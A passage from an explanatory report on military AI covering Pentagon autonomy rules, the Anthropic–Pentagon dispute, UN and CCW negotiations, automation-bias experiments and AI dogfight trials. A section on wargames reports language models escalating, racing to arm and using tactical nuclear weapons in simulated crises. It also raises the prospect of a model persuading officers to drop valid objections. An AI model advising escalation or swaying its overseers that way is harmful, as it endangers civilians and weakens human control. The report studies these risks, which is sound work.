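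The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. A war in which the enemy jams every radio link would presumably qualify, which is also when commanders would most want autonomous weapons.

The directive is an internal instruction, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In the defense act for 2024, Congress required only that the department report any change within 30 days.

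### The strategy of January 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The directive, by contrast, delays some weapons so that officials can check them. The strategy orders the department to make new commercial models available to its users within 30 days of their public release, and starts a project on fighting with and against swarms. It also sets up a body that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes.

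The strategy did not repeal the directive, and a Pentagon contract signed seven weeks later still cited the 2023 version. But the directive is an internal requirement that no statute imposes. It specifies who can waive it, so the new body may have no power over it. Still, officials ordered to remove obstacles will probably read "urgent military need" and "appropriate" more generously than officials ordered to be careful, even if the text stays the same.

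The strategy also required the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days, which led to a conflict with one of its suppliers.

### Other governments

Few governments have published anything as specific as the directive. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on defence AI opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This may not be much stricter than the American standard, despite how it sounds, because "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and involvement throughout the life cycle can include the design stage.

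China has called for a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the CCW treats an autonomous weapon as "unacceptable" only if it is lethal, acts without any human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what its makers expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A loitering munition that its operator can recall would fall outside the definition, however many targets it chose. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed the 40 countries that favoured new law and marked China as supporting a ban "on use only", which would still allow development.

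Russia rejects new rules. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* in September 2026, the Russian delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with humanitarian law but said that states should decide for themselves what form that control takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Israel also maintains that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch named Israel, Russia, India and the United States as the four states chiefly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations in 2021.

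All five governments endorse some form of human control, judgment or involvement, but none has bound itself to have a person approve each attack.

### How suppliers came to set limits

A company that makes a large AI model can restrict how customers use it in two ways. It can write conditions into its contract or usage policy, though customers could break these without its knowledge. It can also build restrictions into the product, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping it on servers where company staff can watch for misuse. An arms manufacturer has much less technical control, because it cannot alter or switch off a shell it has already delivered.

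For a time, AI companies loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In February 2025, Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had accepted a great deal of military work, including on classified networks, but it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it drop both restrictions and allow every lawful use. Officials said that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

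Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on 26 February 2026. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than most campaigners'. He accepted that they might one day be critical for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He said he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. His objection rests on the compliance argument rather than the dignity argument, so better models could eventually remove it.

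The government did much more than cancel a contract. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the president's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could use Claude. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government may treat a supplier it disagrees with. Neither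 court had to decide whether language models should control weapons.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It said it had the same concerns, but the contract wording it published bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack, so on this point the contract adds little to rules that the Pentagon wrote and can change. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, which may matter more because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. According to press reports, xAI accepted all lawful uses.

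Suppliers' limits probably affect autonomous weapons less than the attention they received suggests. A small drone has no use for a large language model. It needs a compact image-recognition program, which armies can buy elsewhere or write themselves. The limits matter more for planning and target recommendation, where large language models are useful and a person usually still approves the attack.

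### From eleven principles to a draft

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to start discussions on autonomous weapons, and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue them. The group's best-known early product is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding, and they deliberately omit any requirement for human control over each weapon or attack. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures to prevent the development*, a campaign group's account of the 2019 session, describes delegates working until three in the morning while Russia and the United States objected to references to human control.

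Most states that want new law came to favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagree over which weapons to ban. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. A more cautious version would ban only weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which adds little because using them is already unlawful.

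Between 2024 and 2026, the group met for thirty days in total to write a "set of elements of an instrument", under a mandate that left open what kind of instrument it would be. It adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, the elements cover:

- a description of the weapons;
- the application of humanitarian law to them, with related prohibitions;
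- a requirement of "control and human judgment", with measures to put it into practice;
- steps to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its use and likely effects;
- responsibility and accountability.

The phrase "control and human judgment" combines the campaigners' standard, control, with the American one, judgment. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", so it could apparently include a decision made well before the attack. The American delegate praised these paragraphs warmly, perhaps a sign that they would require his government to change little. Seven years earlier, though, the United States had resisted even discussing human control in these terms.

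Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in the final week Russia, the United States and others got references to design and development removed, along with the mention of ethical considerations. The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" were also removed. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognised an existing rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The text still partly covers this by requiring people to understand a weapon's likely effects, but that does not oblige them to make an erratic weapon predictable.

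The delegates disagreed about whether the report they had adopted kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said that it did, while Cuba regretted its loss. Both readings are possible if the upper tier contains only weapons that are already illegal to use.

Before the last cuts, the ICRC (2026) had welcomed an August draft as a fair record of where states agreed, but said it still lacked several critical elements. France wanted further work on issues including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and testing standards. The United States also wanted more work on modifications. Its directive already requires a new review after a substantial change, so this is one of the few areas where an international rule could copy an existing national one.

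### What the General Assembly votes show

Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and a majority is enough to pass a resolution. According to the Arms Control Association, this is why supporters of a treaty took their case there after being blocked at the CCW. Resolutions go through the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, before the full Assembly votes. The figures below come from Human Rights Watch (2024), two UN records and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

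| Year | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a fourth resolution with 163 states in favour. Support has hardly changed since 2023, when 164 states voted in favour in the same committee. The 152 votes in favour recorded in the General Assembly that year are not a like-for-like comparison.

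The membership of the two camps has changed more than the totals. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In 2025, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Israel had abstained the year before, while the United States had neither voted against nor abstained. Ukraine, India, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024 but not in 2025, although several of them have good reason to worry about Russian drones. China and Turkey abstained both times.

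The UN General Assembly's resolutions have demanded relatively little. The 2024 resolution arranged informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The 2025 resolution called on the parties to the CCW to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", a phrase that a government can support without wanting negotiations to begin soon. After the 2026 vote, the ICRC spoke of a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A stricter measure is the number of states that had said they were ready to start negotiating binding rules, which Human Rights Watch put at 76 in September 2026. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW. That is about 55% of the 128 parties, a much smaller majority than the 163 states represent in the UN.

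### The November 2026 conference

Parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, the CCW's term for a binding agreement on a type of weapon. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also called for a protocol. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed such negotiations, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

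Early on Saturday morning, after all-night talks, the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, uses "develop", which is probably a translation of the French *élaborer*.

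The parties have conceded a more definite task for the group since 2021, when they told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots quoted those words with disgust in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states*. In 2023, the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself, though the verb "elaborate" dates from 2021. The group may also recommend whether the result should be binding, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is among the options.

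Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions seem fair, because the parties have agreed to write a document but any one of them can still stop it from being finished or becoming law.

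### Who opposed binding rules

Reports of the conference differ on which countries obstructed progress. RTS named the United States and Russia. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying *The Guardian*, reported that Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, while the United States hesitated over a binding treaty but sought a compromise. It also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of binding law, yet reported that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since four of the six listed countries belong to NATO.

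Governments' own statements at the preparatory meeting in September are better evidence of their policies, though some policies may have shifted by November. The table sets these statements beside the governments' 2025 votes in the General Assembly.

| State | What its delegate said in September 2026 | 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; the group should remain a forum for discussion | Against |
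| United States | Several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges on national practice | Against |
| India | More time to deliberate; no stigma on the technology | Not against or abstaining |
| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW; a mandate that everyone can accept | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support; nothing on whether rules should bind | Not against or abstaining |
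| France | The mandate could be one to negotiate, but France would accept another that wins consensus | Not against or abstaining |
| Germany | A new mandate for work on a "meaningful instrument" | Not against or abstaining |
| Japan | Further discussion toward rules that can command consensus | Not against or abstaining |
| South Korea | A mandate acceptable to all, with every major state taking part | Not against or abstaining |
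| Brazil | A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol; another round of deliberation is unacceptable | Not against or abstaining |

Only Russia rejected new restrictions outright. The American statement did not mention a binding treaty, but the programme it set out would have postponed one for years. In November, according to Antena 3, the United States suggested five years. Its 2025 vote is also consistent with postponing a treaty.

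Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all put consensus first, but their statements do not show that they opposed binding rules. France even named a negotiating mandate as a possibility. Because Russia can veto anything in this body, a state that insists on consensus is in practice limited to what Russia accepts, whatever that state would prefer. This may be why a reporter in the room counted the five among the opponents.

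### What the consensus rule does

Under the consensus rule, the 70 parties that wanted negotiations could not outvote the others. The rule also covers procedure, so a state can obstruct without defending a position on weapons. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers. The parties held their annual meeting informally instead. In another procedural dispute in 2026, the conference barred several states that had not joined the convention from the negotiations, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. Nakamitsu regretted that such disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention.

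The rule has serious defenders, including some who do not oppose a treaty. Singapore's delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard but argued that it would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. South Africa wanted negotiations to start but warned that moving them to a rival forum would deepen the divisions. The CCW has also produced binding law. In 1995, its parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But only a few states were interested in blinding lasers, whereas most large armed forces now want some autonomy in their weapons.

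Panama raised a procedural alternative, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, call a special conference to consider a new protocol. No single state could veto the conference, but the states attending would still have to agree on the protocol, so the same obstacle would probably arise later.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that lose patience with the consensus forum can negotiate a treaty outside it, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, in 2008. In both cases, a group of willing states wrote the treaty and invited others to join. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says states can negotiate such a treaty in fifteen months. The General Assembly could also call a conference by majority vote, as it did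 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The three treaties were agreed quickly but have fewer members as a result, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of all of them. The nuclear ban had 74 parties in October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons. Such treaties can still discourage a weapon's sale and use, as Asaro argues of landmines and cluster munitions. But support can weaken when a country feels threatened. By the end of 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania had also left the one on cluster munitions.

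An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind the states least likely to build them, but it could still settle a definition and set rules that other countries might adopt later. Governments could also no longer support a treaty in principle while relying on Russia to block it. Many armed forces say they do not want weapons that target people, so a treaty limited to those weapons might attract more of the important states than one that covered every autonomous weapon.

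### Checking compliance

Inspectors may not find everything even when a treaty covers things they can count, such as the factories, precursors and storage that chemical weapons need. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain Inform* reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's chemical weapons production facilities, but that in 2024 the head of the inspecting organisation still could not confirm that Syria had declared everything.

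An autonomous mode needs only software, so a treaty requiring a person to approve each attack would be hard to verify. Suppose a country let inspectors examine a thousand of its drones. They could read each drone's program and confirm that it waits for approval, but the following week the country could install a version that doesn't, just as it installs ordinary updates. To rule this out, the inspectors would need continuing access to the drones' software, which would also show them how to jam or deceive the drones. No military power is likely to give a rival that access.

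Investigators can learn more after an attack. If a recovered drone has no antenna, that is good evidence that nobody was steering it, but a person may still have chosen the target before launch. Logs could show whether someone did, if they recorded what the weapon's sensors detected, what its software selected and what its operator approved. The owner would hold the logs and could alter or withhold them, so they would be more useful to a country's own courts than to a foreign inspector. A rule requiring such records would come under "traceability", one of the words that the expert group removed from its text in September.

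Limits on targets and locations are easier to observe than a person's approval. Outsiders can often tell from wreckage and video whether a weapon hit vehicles or people, how far from the front it was, and whether similar weapons keep striking in towns. Treaty drafters could therefore set such limits and accept that they cannot directly check whether an operator approved a strike. One mistaken strike would prove little, since a drone with a human pilot can also hit the wrong person, but a pattern of strikes would be harder to dismiss as error.

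The United States and India have proposed a more modest form of checking, in which states would tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. The United States called this a way to build confidence. States could start without a treaty, but each would choose what to disclose, so the others would learn more about its official procedures than about how its units use their weapons.

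## Experiments on people who supervise or follow AI

Even if inspectors could prove that a person approved a strike, the approval would mean little from someone who agreed with whatever the software recommended. Researchers have therefore started giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and checking whether they notice.

These experiments look for both automation bias, in which people accept bad advice from a machine, and algorithm aversion, in which they reject good advice. Either can lead to deaths. Errors in an automated decision aid contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. A study that counts only how often people follow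 the machine's advice therefore can't distinguish good supervision from bad.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments had about 9,000 participants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that in Russia and China they covered only city dwellers. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, in the following steps:

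1. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. In ten further rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.
3. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
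4. They could then keep their first answer or change it.

The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving one.

How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity (having heard or read about AI), experience (having programmed or used AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions), and combined the three measures into an index. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

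| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, though, and few people scored near the top. Three quarters were in roughly the bottom third of the index, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

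Switching answers also doesn't always show automation bias, since someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. Many participants had good reason to want help, as the average score on the five practice aircraft was 2.65, barely better than chance. Those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. A trained operator who can do the task unaided might therefore behave quite differently from most of this sample.

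Whom people followed also depended on how the adviser was described. When it was described as having finished testing, people followed the human more often than the AI, but when it was described as still in testing, they followed the AI more often. Perhaps they thought an unfinished program would still give better advice than a half-trained analyst.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

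Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets switched more often when the adviser had finished its testing (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), but whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference. Neither factor had much effect on the young civilians.

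The experiment cannot establish that military training caused the gap, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. Before receiving any advice, they were already better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52%). They also knew more about AI, included far more men, and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. But they could not adjust for everything that makes someone apply to a military academy, and they say they can't definitively prove the effect of training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

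The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks doubtful. The AI was right half the time, so about 258 of the 516 cadet trials should have included correct advice. If cadets really rejected it 229 times, they ignored it in almost nine cases out of ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may stick to an answer because they are confident in it, rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

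A more basic problem is that the advice in both experiments was right only half the time in a task with two possible answers, so it contained no information, whatever participants heard about its testing. They could have done no better than to ignore it. The cadets' reluctance to switch helped them here, but it would reduce their accuracy with a program that is right 95% of the time.

The low rate of automation bias also may not carry over to better software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because an operator who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. An army that buys more accurate software may therefore have less attentive supervisors. It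 could still make fewer errors overall, but the supervisors would catch a smaller share of the software's remaining errors.

### Tests closer to combat

Two other studies gave military personnel tasks closer to real targeting decisions. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of a decision support system for military targeting. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it included two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

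In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment that compared strike decisions based on information from an AI system with those based on information from human intelligence officers. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from the officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

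This study seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Its sample is much larger than those in the experiments with cadets, and participants were more cautious about the machine when more civilians were at risk. Reports of very short reviews in Gaza seem to conflict with this finding, but officers in a war work under orders, tired and with other targets waiting, and a survey experiment can hardly reproduce those conditions. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

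If participants trust a human intelligence officer more than a program, they may still trust both too much. Testing this would require knowing how often they approved targets that the evidence in front of them should have ruled out. For the same reason, closing the gap in trust is an improvement only if people become more willing to approve good targets but not bad ones. The abstract does say that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

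The Australian experiment tested mistakes more directly. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance patrol. Each cadet watched twelve clips, each about twenty seconds long, and could fire a remote weapon by clicking a mouse. In some clips, a person in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets' orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

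The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or none. Each label was a box around an object with a word beside it, like those an image-recognition program produces. Wrong labels should have led to more wrong decisions if the cadets deferred to the software, and correct labels to fewer if it helped them. The researchers detected neither effect, so the cadets apparently relied on their own judgment of what they saw.

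With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed an effect that was small but still important. A study of this size would probably not detect wrong labels causing one more unlawful shot in every fifty encounters. The scenes were also easy to interpret. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits its conclusion to relatively straightforward situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

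That limit may explain much of the difference between these results and the fears of rubber-stamping. The Australian cadets could see the camera for themselves, and the West Point cadets could compare the wings with a guide. An officer who receives a name and a score from a program that has searched millions of phone records has nothing comparable to check. She can ask for more evidence, but it may come from the same program. None of these experiments shows what people do when the machine is their only source.

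These experiments also concern one decision at a time. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than eight hours to review a day's targets. Even if she judged every target carefully, the army would still attack far more of them than before, since the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding.

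### What officers say they trust

Surveys can reach more senior people than these experiments do, though they record opinions rather than behaviour. In October 2023, the American officer and researcher Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, well above the level of a single strike. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature contributed to their trust. A system's technical features, how the military would use it and its oversight all affected the officers' trust.

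Lushenko has also asked service members about fighting alongside AI-enabled weapons. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, he describes an experiment that varied nine attributes, covering how the military would use the technology, for what outcomes and under what oversight. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, also titled *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a rival of similar strength. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation.

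These officers' answers suggest that they would not accept everything a computer tells them. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who wrote *Killer Robots*, also surveyed American cadets, and Kahn and colleagues describe military respondents in this research as trusting of AI in theory but conservative about its proper use. Still, someone who says in a survey that oversight is important may not exercise much of it on a night shift. The aircraft experiments are better evidence of how much oversight people exercise because they recorded what participants did after receiving advice, although the task was simpler.

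### Ways to improve supervision

Only some of the proposed remedies have experimental support. The table separates the features that researchers varied from those that remain recommendations.

| Feature | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Telling users how well someone has tested the system | Varied at random in the aircraft task; cadets relied more on well-tested advisers |
| Giving more information behind a recommendation | Tested with Israeli personnel; removed their preference for human sources |
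| Training people in AI and military judgment | Cadets did better than civilians, but nobody assigned the training at random |
| Allowing more time | Only a difference between seven and ten seconds, mixed with how much of the aircraft was visible |
| Showing the uncertainty of each recommendation | Not varied in the aircraft or video tasks |
| Imposing a delay, or adding a second reviewer | Not varied in the aircraft or video tasks |

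Training to reduce automation bias has the widest official support. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI that calls for it. In a 2025 draft, the CCW's expert group also told states to detect, correct or reduce the bias as far as possible. An army could test such training fairly easily by giving it to a random half of a group of recruits and then having everyone do the same targeting task. That would settle the question the West Point comparison leaves open.

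Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. To follow this advice, a screen could show the original photograph and ask the officer to mark what she thinks is a weapon before revealing the program's answer. Adding only a confident paragraph about why the target is valid might increase misplaced trust.

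Test results describe how reliable a program is in general, but an officer also needs to know whether a particular recommendation is unreliable, for example because smoke covered half the picture. People in the aircraft task were told only about the testing, which was misleading because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other adviser.

A delay would give people a chance to check, and would be one way to follow Grounded Curiosity's advice to work at human speed. In the aircraft task, the harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about three and a half percentage points. But those rounds both gave people less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Ten seconds is also a short delay. And if the officer has no independent source to consult, even an extra ten minutes may not help her check.

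Adding a second reviewer could help much less than it would if the two people's mistakes were independent, because they would probably look at the same screen and know that the other was checking too. If their mistakes were independent and each followed wrong advice 8% of the time, both would follow it in fewer than one case in a hundred.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other research studies the AI adviser rather than the person, by testing what large language models do when they play governments in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days. Each country chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

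All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and they tended to enter arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a base version of GPT-4, which lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. All five models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history and as a template for later work.

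Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, addressed this by using a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis to compare the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models standing in for teams of experts. Humans and models agreed on much at a high level but differed significantly on individual actions.

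The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the team straight away or first wrote out a discussion among the players. These imaginary discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A commander who used such a model to predict how a reckless opponent would behave could therefore get much the same answer as for a cautious one.

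Escalation may also be easier to reduce than the early results suggested. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation. The escalation rate therefore depends on the instructions and the rules of the game as well as the model, and a ministry that later changed the instructions would need to test again.

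In the most recent of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the 21 games, but all-out strategic attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but no model ever chose to give way or withdraw.

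The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real president, because Payne began with a severe crisis and offered nuclear options, the models faced no consequences, and he ran only 21 games. He also had no human teams play the same game, so the figure can't show that the models were more aggressive than people.

His comparison between games with and without a deadline is more informative, because only that rule changes. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in the open-ended game but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A military that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could therefore be misled about the advice the model would give in an emergency, when staff would also have the least time to question it.

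The obvious next experiment would combine the two lines of research by having officers supervise a language model during a crisis. Participants in the aircraft task received only a recommendation, whereas a language model can argue for its advice, answer objections and sound well informed. This could help an officer find a flaw in a plan, but it could also persuade her to drop a valid objection.

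Governments may also have a reason to want less supervision in a nuclear crisis. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because these systems reduce human control. An opponent who believes that nobody can stop the response will find it harder to dismiss the threat as a bluff. However, removing human control also means that nobody can stop a response to a false alarm.

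## Trials and demonstrations of military AI

Researchers in those experiments mostly studied what people do with a machine's advice, or what advice a machine gives. Armed forces and government laboratories have also tested how well software does military work, such as flying a fighter, drafting a battle plan, coordinating drones and breaking into computer networks. Success in such a test doesn't mean units could rely on the software in war, because the organisers choose the place, opponent and rules.

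### Air combat

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight tournament with a simulated gunfight between an F-16 pilot and the winning program, made by a small company, Heron Systems. The program won all five rounds. It had advantages it would lack in a real aircraft, since the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and it could take risks without wrecking a jet.

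DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI piloted it in twelve flight tests in December 2022, both in close dogfights and in fights beyond visual range. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Such differences are to be expected, because a program trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors.

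In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first test of its kind in the air. According to an officer quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team started with the AI defending, then had it attack, and then had it fly nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the jets would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second.

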